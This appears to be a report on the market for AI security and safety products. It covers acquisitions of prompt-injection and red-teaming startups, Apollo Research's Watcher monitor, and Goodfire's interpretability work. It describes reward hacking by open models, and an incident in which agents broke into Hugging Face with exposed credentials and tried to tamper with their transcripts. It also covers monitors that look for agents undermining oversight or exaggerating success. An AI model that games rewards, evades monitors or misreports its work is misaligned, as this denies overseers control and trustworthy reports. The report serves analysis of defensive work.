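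Governments' existing contracts could help them check the assessors they license. An authority that owns private tests and employs people who can run them can repeat a sample of assessments instead of having to trust the assessors. But the pool of experts is so small that governments and developers often hire the same ones. SecureBio is helping the Commission build biological evaluations and has also tested OpenAI's Astra. Faculty has worked for the British institute and will work inside Anthropic. These firms bring the Commission and the institute knowledge of real models that few others have, but they could also pass secret test questions to a developer or be lenient towards a client when advising its regulator. A public agency can reduce these risks by having its own staff write the final questions and by barring suppliers from any assessment of a developer that pays them.

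## Sales, acquisitions and buyer surveys in AI security

Businesses that run chatbots and agents on someone else's model are the most numerous customers for AI safety products. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but more than 800 customers pay Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, for a single AI security product. In 2025, security companies spent about $1.1 billion buying four startups that developed such products. The acquisitions are good evidence that large firms expect demand to grow, but they don't establish that the startups had already sold much.

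### What the products do and cost

An insurance company might use an agent to read customers' claims, look up their policies and approve small payments. A prompt-injection filter would check each email before the agent reads it and withhold any that resembled an attack. A data-leak control would check what the agent writes, for example to stop it from quoting another customer's medical history. Some products also monitor staff. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) describes Prompt Security's platform as protecting workers from risky AI applications. A typical risk is an employee pasting a confidential contract into a public chatbot.

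Automated red-teaming software sends the agent many attacks and gives the insurer's engineers a list of the ones that worked. They can run it before launch and after every update. Lakera, a Swiss startup, sold this testing as Lakera Red and its filter as Lakera Guard, according to CyberScoop. CalypsoAI, an Irish and American startup, offered both in one platform.

Agent monitoring tracks what an agent does, such as which files it opens and which commands it runs. Related products manage credentials, the keys and tokens that software uses to identify itself. In May 2026 Cisco agreed to buy Astrix Security, which specialises in credentials for automated systems and AI agents. Cisco didn't disclose the price, but Security Boulevard's *Cisco Fortifies AI Defenses with Acquisition of Astrix Security* (2026) cites press reports that put it at about $400 million. Restricting an agent's credentials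 limits the damage when a filter fails. If the insurer's agent holds a key that only lets it read policies, a hidden instruction can't make it send money.

Customers find out about a filter's false alarms much sooner than about the attacks it misses. Check Point, the Israeli security company that bought Lakera, advertised that Lakera detected more than 98 per cent of attacks and had a false-positive rate below 0.5 per cent. At that rate, a business that receives a million harmless messages a day could still have nearly 5,000 of them blocked. It would get complaints within hours, but might not notice a successful attack for months. Customers will therefore press the vendor harder about false alarms than about rare attacks, and the vendor can most easily reduce false alarms by blocking fewer messages.

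Most of these products are sold by subscription. SentinelOne (2025), another American security company, reports that its contracts typically run for one to three years and that some charge by use. The clearest evidence on prices comes from Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 1 September. The company's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said that its AI security product, Prisma AIRS, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force. The product has just over 800 customers, so the average is about $125,000 a year each. The typical customer probably pays less, because a few large contracts raise the average. One payments company committed a high seven-figure sum to Prisma AIRS as part of a $53 million deal for several products.

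### The acquisitions

Four of the six main purchases since 2024 have a disclosed price. Check Point (2026) gave its price in its annual results, and three buyers gave theirs in filings to the American securities regulator: Palo Alto Networks (2025), SentinelOne and F5 (2026), which sells software for running and protecting applications. The other two buyers did not disclose their prices. Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) gives only the completion date of its purchase of Robust Intelligence, whose software tests AI models for safety and security problems. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming tools, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the terms were undisclosed.

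| Startup | Buyer | Date | Price | Status of the price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completed 24 September 2024 | Unknown | Undisclosed | Cisco |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed 22 July 2025 | $634.5 million | Disclosed | Palo Alto Networks |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Completed 5 September 2025 | $159.3 million | Disclosed; press had reported $250–300 million | SentinelOne |
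| CalypsoAI | F5 | Completed 26 September 2025 | $145.2 million | Disclosed; F5 had announced $180 million | F5 |
| Lakera | Check Point | Completed October–December 2025 | About $190 million | Disclosed, net of cash; press had estimated $300 million | Check Point |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced 9 March 2026 | Unknown | Undisclosed | OpenAI |

The reported prices of Prompt Security and Lakera were more than 50% higher than the disclosed ones. Globes' *Check Point buys Swiss AI security co Lakera* and Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* both gave an estimate of $300 million for Lakera. The reported and disclosed figures may differ partly because they include different things. When Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, for example, it gave Protect AI's employees $106.5 million in share awards but counted only $27.1 million of that towards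 the price, because the rest is pay for future work. With all the awards included, the deal cost $713.9 million. Check Point's figure for Lakera is also net of cash, which normally means the price minus the cash Lakera held.

Other security companies made similar purchases. Calcalist mentions that Cato Networks bought Aim and Tenable bought Apex. In February 2026, Check Point announced that it had bought Cyata, which finds and controls the AI agents running in a company.

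### What the buyers paid for

When one company buys another, its accountants estimate the value of each asset acquired, including the technology and the business expected from existing customers. The rest of the price is called goodwill. The filings therefore give a rough idea of how much of the price buyers paid for existing sales.

| Purchase | Price | Goodwill | Technology | Customer relationships |
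|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $634.5 million | $515.8 million (81%) | $70.0 million | None recorded |
| Prompt Security | $159.3 million | $130.4 million (82%) | $20.0 million | $1.6 million |
| CalypsoAI | $145.2 million | $114.2 million (79%) | $16.9 million | None recorded |
| IBM's QRadar business, for comparison | $1,142.6 million | $700.7 million (61%) | $12.0 million | $464.0 million |

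Palo Alto Networks bought the assets of QRadar, an established security business, in August 2024. QRadar's existing customers accounted for 41 per cent of the price, and Palo Alto Networks expected those relationships to last 12 years. When SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, existing customers accounted for 1 per cent of the price, and SentinelOne expected those relationships to last two years. F5 states that CalypsoAI's revenue and earnings were not material to its own. CalypsoAI could still have sold several million dollars' worth of software a year, because F5 takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter.

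Buyers have also assigned little or no value to customers when acquiring other kinds of security startups. Palo Alto Networks recorded no customer relationships when it bought three other security startups between 2022 and 2023, for $198 million to $459 million each. SentinelOne valued the customers of PingSafe, a cloud security startup, at $2.7 million out of a price of $83 million. Large security companies often buy a startup for its engineers and a product they can sell through their own sales force. Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne both attribute the goodwill in their AI deals mainly to the staff and the expected benefits of combining the businesses. Lakera had 70 employees, according to Globes, so Check Point paid about $2.7 million per employee.

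The technology may also age quickly. SentinelOne expects Prompt Security's technology to stay useful for only two years, compared with five for the technology of a data company it bought in the same month. F5 expects CalypsoAI's to last a little over four years, and Palo Alto Networks expects Protect AI's to last five. These are accounting estimates, but two years is plausible for a filter that has to keep up with new attacks on new models.

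BlueDot's argument that revenue is a reality check is weaker for startups that can be sold this early. CalypsoAI had raised just over $40 million, according to SecurityWeek, and F5 paid more than three times that to acquire it. Founders and investors can therefore profit from a product before many customers have tried it. The larger company eventually finds out whether customers will pay for the product, but it may keep an unprofitable module for years because it helps to sell the rest of its software.

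For most of the startups, the only public financial information from before the sale is about fundraising. Robust Intelligence had announced $44 million in funding, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million and was valued at $86 million in July 2025.

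### Prisma AIRS and the two tests

Prisma AIRS comes closest to passing the market test. Arora called it the fastest-growing product in the company's history, and its $100 million a year is far more than the £17.3 million total value of the British government's fourteen contracts for AI safety work. But it reached $100 million within four quarters of going on general sale. Even a customer who signed a one-year contract in the first month would barely have had time to renew, and customers with three-year contracts won't decide whether to renew until 2028 or later.

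Bundling makes the demand harder to measure. When the payments company signed its $53 million deal, the two sides had to divide the total among several products, and a seller that wants to show growth in AI security has a reason to assign more of the price to its AI security products. Palo Alto Networks reports that customers who standardise on its platforms spend over 20 per cent more with it year over year, but that figure covers everything they buy. The company has not published what Prisma AIRS costs to develop and sell, though buying Protect AI alone cost as much as six years of the product's revenue at the current rate.

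Most of these sales do as badly on the risk test as the bank's filter, for the same reasons. Products that control credentials have a stronger claim to passing it, depending on who uses them. In the Hugging Face attack, agents got in after one of them found working credentials exposed on the internet. Software that found and cancelled such credentials would have blocked that route, although 700 agents might have found another. Arora used the summer's incidents at AI developers to argue for giving every agent an identity with limited permissions.

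He also reported several orders worth at least $1 million each from a new group of buyers that includes governments, cloud companies and frontier AI developers. These customers mainly want to protect large data centres. Better security at a developer could make it harder for a criminal to steal a dangerous model or for a misaligned one to escape, so a firewall sold to a developer may reduce catastrophic risk more than an AI security product sold to a shop. But developers would have bought firewalls anyway, which limits the credit the vendor deserves.

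### What happens to the research

The buyers mostly planned to absorb what they had bought. RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025) reports that Protect AI's team and technology would become part of Prisma AIRS and extend its red-teaming, model scanning and agent protection. F5 is building CalypsoAI's tools into its own platform, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security to add to its existing products. Researchers in these teams may well keep finding new attacks, but they now also have to spend time integrating products.

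Check Point made the clearest commitment to research. According to Calcalist, it planned to build a global centre for AI security around Lakera, based at Lakera's Zurich office. Lakera had research-trained staff, including 11 people with doctorates, and more than 80 million attack patterns collected from Gandalf, its system for testing AI defences. Both would be slow to replace. Check Point has over 100,000 customers, so it can use the attack patterns to protect many more organisations. But it could also stop publishing work that helps competitors.

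Promptfoo's position is more delicate because its new owner, OpenAI, makes models that Promptfoo's customers test. OpenAI plans to put the technology into Frontier, its platform for building AI agents, and to continue the open-source version. Promptfoo has promised to keep supporting models from a range of providers, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*. But a company that uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic one now depends on a tool that OpenAI owns. OpenAI could favour its own models without rigging any test, for example by adding support for them first.

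Open code reduces that danger because outsiders can read the tests and maintain their own copy if OpenAI neglects the original. They can't do this with features that exist only in Frontier, and OpenAI has more to gain commercially from those. The purchase could still help reduce catastrophic risk if OpenAI used Promptfoo's methods on its own unreleased models, but its announcement is about tools for businesses that build agents on its platform.

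### Why businesses buy

Much of what the public hears about buyers' motives comes from sellers. Cisco's announcement of the Robust Intelligence deal cites the company's own 2024 AI Readiness Index, in which 95 per cent of respondents believed that AI would significantly affect IT infrastructure and security. A manager could agree with that because they expect AI to improve security or because they fear attacks, and agreeing doesn't commit them to spending money. Cisco sells both infrastructure and security, so the survey supports its sales pitch whichever of the two respondents had in mind.

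Promptfoo's reach is also less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI reports that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, trust Promptfoo's tools. That would be more than 125 companies, but Promptfoo has a free open-source version, and the count could include companies where only one engineer downloaded it. Prisma AIRS's 800 customers are better evidence because that count comes with a revenue figure.

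Sellers' pitches are more informative, since vendors learn which arguments work on customers. Donnchadh Casey, the chief executive of CalypsoAI, said in F5's announcement of the purchase that businesses want to adopt AI quickly while avoiding data leaks, unsafe outputs and compliance failures. OpenAI promised Frontier's customers protection against prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools, along with reports to help them document their testing and meet growing expectations about governance and compliance. Neither pitch covers threats to people outside the customer's business, which is what Shavell's model would predict.

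The references to compliance suggest that some of the revenue comes from purchases made to meet requirements. A bank may buy a filter both to stop attacks and to show its examiner a record of them, and the invoice would be the same for either purpose. The record can be useful in itself, because investigators need to know what an agent did before they can explain a failure. It becomes compliance theatre if the bank sets the filter to log attacks without blocking them and nobody reads the log.

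A survey could separate these motives by asking about behaviour rather than attitudes. It would ask budget holders what their company paid last year, whether it renewed the subscription, and whether a law or contract required the product or an auditor asked for it. It would also have to include companies that considered buying and decided against it. Even an independent sponsor can get overly favourable results by surveying only existing customers, or by asking compliance staff how important compliance is.

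Market researchers' totals are weaker evidence than any of this. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, from a company that sells market reports to founders and investors, counts $817 million in 33 funding rounds between January 2025 and March 2026. The largest round, $150 million, went to LMArena, which ranks models largely by which answers people prefer. The list also includes a deepfake detection company. The five largest rounds make up 56 per cent of the money, and none of the 33 company descriptions mentions mass casualties or loss of control. Because the total includes no sales, a forecast that extrapolated its growth would predict investors' enthusiasm for a loosely defined category.

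### Apollo Research and Watcher

Apollo Research is trying to sell to the same businesses without giving up its work on catastrophic risk. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving the charity that had sponsored it and becoming a public benefit corporation. The main reason it gave was rapidly growing demand for its research and evaluations, which it said a nonprofit would struggle to meet on a large scale. The announcement came six months before the Hugging Face attack and eight months before developers pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, so neither event can explain that demand.

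The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Donors had paid for the work, so a low price would have transferred their money to investors. The venture firm 50Y led the first investment round, which was to pay for a separate product team. Donors still support Apollo's governance work and part of its research.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, and the first mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. With one seat of three, or two of six, mission directors can object to a decision but can't block it without support from at least one other board member, unless the company's rules also give them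 a veto. Apollo was still working on further safeguards.

Watcher, the product, monitors coding agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes two parts:

- Watcher Live follows an agent as it works, and can block an action or steer the agent back to its task.
- Watcher Analyze keeps a record of current and past agents, so that a security team can study failures and receive alerts.

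The customer's security team sets the limits that no agent may cross, and engineers configure the rest. Apollo compares the product to the software that companies use to manage employees' laptops and detect attacks on them. The product checks for failures such as leaked secrets, exaggerated claims of success, actions beyond the assigned task, and attempts to undermine oversight.

Apollo Research has not yet shown that Watcher can support itself through sales. Apollo reports in a recruitment post that many organisations have deployed it and that interest is growing, but a deployment can be a free trial, and Apollo hasn't published revenue or renewal figures. Investors are still funding Watcher's development.

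Watcher does better than most security products on the risk test, because an agent that undermines oversight could lead to catastrophe and Watcher can block its actions. It is less certain that the work would have gone undone without Apollo, since developers build monitors for their own agents and large security companies now sell agent monitoring too. Apollo's best argument is that few of those products look for deception or subversion. Watcher's value also depends on the customer, because monitoring agents that do research inside an AI developer could matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, while monitoring agents that maintain a retailer's website would matter little. Apollo gives priority to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, so its first customers may be closer to the AI developer than to the retailer.

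Apollo has a fairly concrete plan for applying lessons from ordinary customers to more dangerous systems. Within its monitoring team, a research group builds monitors, a product group turns them into something customers can use, and reports from deployments go back to the researchers. Apollo also intends to publish its findings so that developers can improve their own monitors. It has red-teamed an Anthropic system called auto mode and plans similar campaigns with other developers. Hobbhahn's argument for safety products depends on these lessons carrying over, and publications and tests at developers would be better evidence of that than Watcher's sales.

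By May 2026 Apollo had made evaluations of today's models its second research priority, behind the study of how scheming might arise in future ones, because current tests can't show what the next generation will do. No business customer would have asked for that change, so it is early evidence against mission drift. Drift will be harder to avoid when Watcher's customers want better detection of leaked passwords, a problem they see every week, and the same engineers could be working on subversion, which most customers will never knowingly see.

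Selling Watcher also gives Apollo a new conflict of interest. As an evaluator, it already had a reason to be lenient with OpenAI, its most frequent client. Now it also gains when businesses worry about misaligned agents, because an alarming report on a model helps advertise its monitors. These opposing pressures won't necessarily cancel out, since Apollo could be lenient in a confidential report and alarming in a blog post. If Apollo published its methods and transcripts, outsiders could check for both biases.

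### Vals AI

Vals AI's customers can judge its product for themselves. A law firm choosing a model can look up how the candidates scored on legal tasks, then try the top scorer on its own documents. If the scores are misleading, the firm will soon notice. Akerlof's problem of good sellers leaving the market is therefore much less serious here than in tests for hidden sabotage.

Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC. That growth doesn't necessarily reflect sales. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, the $40 million the company announced in August would cover the $9 million annual payroll for more than four years with no customers. The business could plausibly pass the market test, since model makers want good scores to advertise and companies that use AI want to avoid expensive mistakes, but the test requires published revenue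 and repeat customers.

The industry benchmarks fail the first question of the risk test, because a model that misreads a contract or a tax rule can cause a client serious losses but doesn't threaten mass casualties or the loss of human control. The scores do affect which models buyers choose. They may also lead developers to work on whatever the benchmarks measure, which makes models more capable and only incidentally safer.

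Like the rating agencies, Vals AI also has a conflict of interest if it takes money from the developers it ranks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Vals AI is better placed than most evaluators to resist this pressure, because it could earn its income from companies that use models and want an honest ranking. Evaluators that test models for scheming have few such customers.

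### The AI Underwriting Company

The AI Underwriting Company ties insurance against losses from AI to a standard. In this kind of arrangement, an assessor checks a customer's AI system against the standard, and the insurer bases its terms on the result.

The arrangement gives whoever pays the claims a reason to insist on strict tests. Suppose a lenient assessment lets through a flawed customer-service agent and raises the chance of a $5 million claim by two percentage points. That would cost the insurer $100,000 on average, which could easily exceed the profit from keeping the client. The insurer loses this money even if nobody discovers that the test was lenient, whereas an ordinary evaluator loses money only if someone does. The incentive is weaker if one company sets the standard and sells the policies for a commission while others pay the claims. Those others then have to check the standard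 themselves.

Whether such insurance passes the market test depends on why customers buy it. Many small AI companies would buy a certificate and a policy because a large client's contract required them, which counts as mandated demand. But the client may have been free to choose whether to require them. If it requires insurance because it has found that insured suppliers cause fewer losses, its demand is real. If its lawyers copied the clause from another contract, the certificate may be compliance theatre even though no government required it. Premiums would also have to cover claims over several years, since an insurer can look profitable until its first large loss.

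Insurance does less well on the risk test, because a policy limit has the same effect as limited assets in Shavell's model. Suppose the limit is $50 million and a lenient assessment raises the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a million. The expected harm to society rises by $10 million, but the insurer's expected cost rises by only $50. Insurance can therefore make assessors careful about wrong refunds and leaked records while leaving them almost indifferent to the worst outcomes.

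Insurance could still help indirectly. Claims would create records of how AI agents fail and what those failures cost, information that businesses otherwise have good reason to hide. If the standard required every insured agent to have limited credentials and a working monitor, those controls would spread to companies that would never have bought them to prevent a catastrophe. The insurer would keep the requirement only as long as it also reduced ordinary claims.

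## Goodfire and the market for interpretability tools

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, sells tools that examine the computation inside an AI system, whereas filters and monitors check what goes in and what comes out. Its chief executive is Eric Ho, the RippleMatch co-founder who wrote the early list of ideas for safety businesses. Goodfire has announced $207 million of investment, some of it from Anthropic, and OpenAI discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion. Businesses have used its tools to find personal data in chat messages and to study a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. OpenAI has now agreed to let Goodfire's researchers look for misbehaviour in models during training.

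### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the model represents the token as a list of numbers, called its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta lets anyone download, the list has 4,096 numbers. The numbers depend on the context as well as the token, so "Paris" has a different list in a sentence about the city than in one about a person called Paris.

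A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. To build a probe that finds people's names, an engineer collects texts with every name labelled, runs them through the model and records the activations. The simplest kind of probe then learns to compute

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If p for some token is 0.97, the customer's software might delete that token. A simple probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token if the customer runs the model anyway, whereas a second model that reads the same text adds billions.

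A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about names, but the model may not use that information. To find out, an engineer has to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns to rewrite the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and to rebuild the original numbers from the few entries that remain. The first step is

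z = TopK(W × h)

where W is a table of learned weights and TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Goodfire's main SAE for Llama turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 entries, which researchers call features. Because few features are active at once, many of them correspond to something a person can recognise. On Neuronpedia, a free website for browsing features, one feature of Google's Gemma 2B has the label "information related to rewards programs and benefits". GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote that label, and such labels are guesses.

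Customers can use these tools to detect, explain or change a model's behaviour. A probe detects behaviour, and an SAE can help to explain it, since an engineer can calculate how much each feature contributed to a particular output. To change behaviour, the engineer can strengthen or suppress a feature while the model runs, which researchers call steering, or use a probe's output as a reward in training. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes the company's first public demonstration, which was built around an SAE connected to an ordinary chat window.

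All of this requires access to the model's activations, which a business doesn't have when it rents a closed model over the internet. Goodfire's possible customers are therefore AI developers, companies that train their own specialised models, and businesses willing to run an open model alongside a closed one.

### Investors and the OpenAI approach

Ho founded Goodfire with Dan Balsam, RippleMatch's founding engineer, and Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's interpretability team. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) describes the company as a public benefit corporation that aims to mitigate catastrophic risks. Its first product was meant to help developers debug and edit their models, which appeals to a much wider group of buyers than reducing catastrophic risks does.

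| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed round led by Lightspeed | $7 million |
| April 2025 | Second round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic taking part | $50 million |
| February 2026 | Third round led by B Capital | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI explores a purchase | More than $5 billion; no deal |
| November 2026 | OpenAI agrees to bring in Goodfire's researchers | Undisclosed |

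In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's investment by calling interpretability research one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Anthropic contributed only $1 million of the $50 million, although this was its first direct investment in another startup. Such a small stake is better evidence of Anthropic's scientific interest than of its control over Goodfire.

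According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a senior OpenAI executive raised the possibility of buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers.

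The approach came after failures that had embarrassed OpenAI, so it fits the theory that companies pay for safety when they bear part of the harm. But the deal would also have brought in scarce researchers and kept them from rivals. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in one of them, Nick Cammarata, who had worked at OpenAI. No one paid the $5 billion, so it is weaker evidence of value than the $150 million that investors paid.

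Goodfire's independence also matters for safety. If OpenAI had bought the company, Anthropic or Google could hardly have shown Goodfire the internals of an unreleased model.

### Sales and prices

None of the three funding announcements gives Goodfire's revenue, but the company sells a product, now called Silico. Goodfire describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Verdantix, a research firm, reports that individual researchers can download Silico for a Mac, companies can install an enterprise version on their own infrastructure, and Goodfire offers some consulting. In May 2026 Goodfire announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, which follows a security audit that large customers often ask their suppliers to undergo.

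Much of Goodfire's work for customers looks more like consulting than software. In its February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire says it works with customers "deeply and selectively" and is looking for a few design partners. Such projects can bring in large fees, but Goodfire needs more researchers to take on more of them.

If Goodfire spent $40 million a year, for example, the latest round would last nearly four years without any sales. To break even at that level, it would need 320 customers paying $125,000 each, the average for Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. Goodfire has named only a handful of partners, and some of them may pay nothing, so it hasn't yet shown that it passes the market test.

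### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* is the most detailed public account of work for a business customer. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before passing the messages on to other companies' models. To protect its users, it didn't want anyone to train a detector on their real messages.

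Goodfire therefore trained its probes on English and Japanese messages generated by a language model. In the finished system, Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside the main model, an SAE converts Llama's activations into features, and a probe classifies each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or none.

The difficulty was moving from invented messages to real ones, and probes that used SAE features performed better here than probes that used the raw activations. This surprised Goodfire's researchers, because most earlier studies had found no such advantage. They suggest that the advantage may come from the unusually large difference between the training data and the real data, or from the Japanese text, since the SAE probes had no advantage on English alone.

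Goodfire also tried a more conventional method, fine-tuning DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to find personal data directly. DeBERTa matched the SAE probes at marking the exact beginning and end of each item, and beat them when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice. But it argues that a customer who already runs Llama can add new probes at almost no cost, whereas a fine-tuned model needs further training for each new task and may get worse at the old ones.

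The researchers also compared the probes with models that were given written instructions to find the personal data. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of all personal data that is found. Llama scored 51 per cent when it answered in words, while a probe on its activations scored 96 per cent. However, only the probe had been trained on the task. At comparable accuracy, the probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

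Rakuten deployed the detector on its agent platform, which is better evidence of demand than a laboratory result. Neither company has said what Rakuten paid or whether it has renewed. A leak of phone numbers is not a catastrophe, so the purchase fails the first question of the risk test. But the method may matter more than the product. Safety researchers have few real examples of a model trying to escape human control and must train detectors on invented ones, so it is useful to know that a detector trained this way can work on real data.

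### Fewer hallucinations

Goodfire's funding announcement also states that the company cut a language model's hallucinations, its confident false statements, by half. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, report a 58 per cent reduction for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Their system has four steps:

1. One probe marks the stretches of text that make a factual claim.
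2. Another estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags the suspicious ones.
3. The model looks at each flagged claim again and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the model.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labeled the probes' training data. Scoring every attempt with Gemini would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps of reinforcement learning, while the probes cost about $3,800. The lower cost makes it feasible to train on questions that are too expensive to check one by one.

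The 58 per cent reduction is for the trained model with the whole system attached. Training accounts for only 10 percentage points of it, so a customer who deployed the trained model alone would see hallucinations fall by a tenth. Another 13 points come from repairing individual claims, and the remaining 35 come from inserting the repairs while the model is still writing its answer, which seems to make the model more careful in the rest of the answer. Inserting Gemma's own repairs reduced hallucinations by about 25 points even without any training.

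The probes flagged 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22 per cent, properly retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the rest. It therefore corrected or properly retracted about a third of all its hallucinations.

The trained model made almost exactly as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors just by saying less. In *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, Goodfire claims no loss on standard benchmarks. That is nearly right, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. A more important limitation is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so the system could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

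### Biology and medicine

The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, used Goodfire's tools on Evo 2, its model of DNA. Patrick Hsu, one of Arc's founders, said the tools had helped to extract new biological concepts, and Goodfire staff co-authored the Evo 2 paper. Mayo Clinic is another partner. Goodfire describes the general aims of that work, such as removing misleading correlations from medical models, but its funding announcement reports no specific result.

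Goodfire has published much more about its project with Prima Mente, a company that trained a model called Pleiades on DNA. Pleiades can detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments that circulate in blood. According to Goodfire's customer story, Prima Mente wanted to know which signals the model was using so that the company could test them in the laboratory and move towards regulatory approval.

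The data came from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's. An SAE divided Pleiades' activations into features, nine of which accounted for most of the model's performance. All nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected to find methylation instead, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. They then built a much simpler classifier from fragment-length measurements and tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

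Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports a score of 0.78 for this fragment-length classifier. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would give 0.5. A similar classifier based on methylation scored 0.55. The sample was small, so both scores are very uncertain. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation.

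This result is best described as a promising hypothesis, although Goodfire calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences from taking apart a large AI model. The researchers warn that fragment length might reflect how hospitals collected the samples rather than the disease, and tests on larger groups are under way. Prima Mente still got what it wanted, a short list of signals to check.

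### Cheating models and the work inside OpenAI

The Goodfire research most directly relevant to catastrophic risk is on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. The Hugging Face attack arose from this behaviour.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a search for a sign of such cheating in a model's activations. The researchers took simple made-up coding examples, some with cheating and some without, and computed

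d = average activations with cheating − average activations without it

The result, d, is a direction in the space of activations. The researchers then looked for ordinary internet text whose activations pointed strongly in the same direction. One of the top passages described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Since the original examples were all code, this suggests that d represents something like gaming a measure in general.

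Probes built on this work caught some cheating that a second model missed when it read the first model's written reasoning. Such probes could be valuable because the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

The researchers found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts by three leading open models on three common benchmarks. The behaviour they counted was much milder than breaking into another company, and included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. A probe for that behaviour might miss a model that was sabotaging safety research, and nobody has a large collection of real sabotage to test it on.

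Goodfire is to apply such methods to OpenAI's training runs under an agreement announced alongside those with Apollo, METR and Transluce. Its researchers are to monitor and debug training and help with alignment, with access to signals from inside the models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that its own researchers are the main audience, and comments that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

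Contract work has an advantage for the risk test, because a researcher who spots trouble halfway through a training run can tell the people able to stop it, while a published audit may arrive months later. But the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what it did in response. Goodfire intends to publish findings as the work proceeds, but it also wants to keep a valuable customer.

### Science, reliability and catastrophic risk

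| Work | Customer or partner | Published result | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding personal data | Rakuten | F1 score of 96%; in use | Reliability |
| Reducing hallucinations | None named | 58% fewer with the full system, 10% from training alone | Reliability |
| Interpreting a DNA model | Arc Institute | Praise from a founder, without figures | Science |
| Improving medical models | Mayo Clinic | None in the funding announcement | Science |
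| Alzheimer's signals | Prima Mente | 0.78 on 25 people | Science |
| Detecting reward hacking | None named | Caught cases that a second model missed | Catastrophic risk |
| Monitoring training runs | OpenAI | None so far | Catastrophic risk and reliability |

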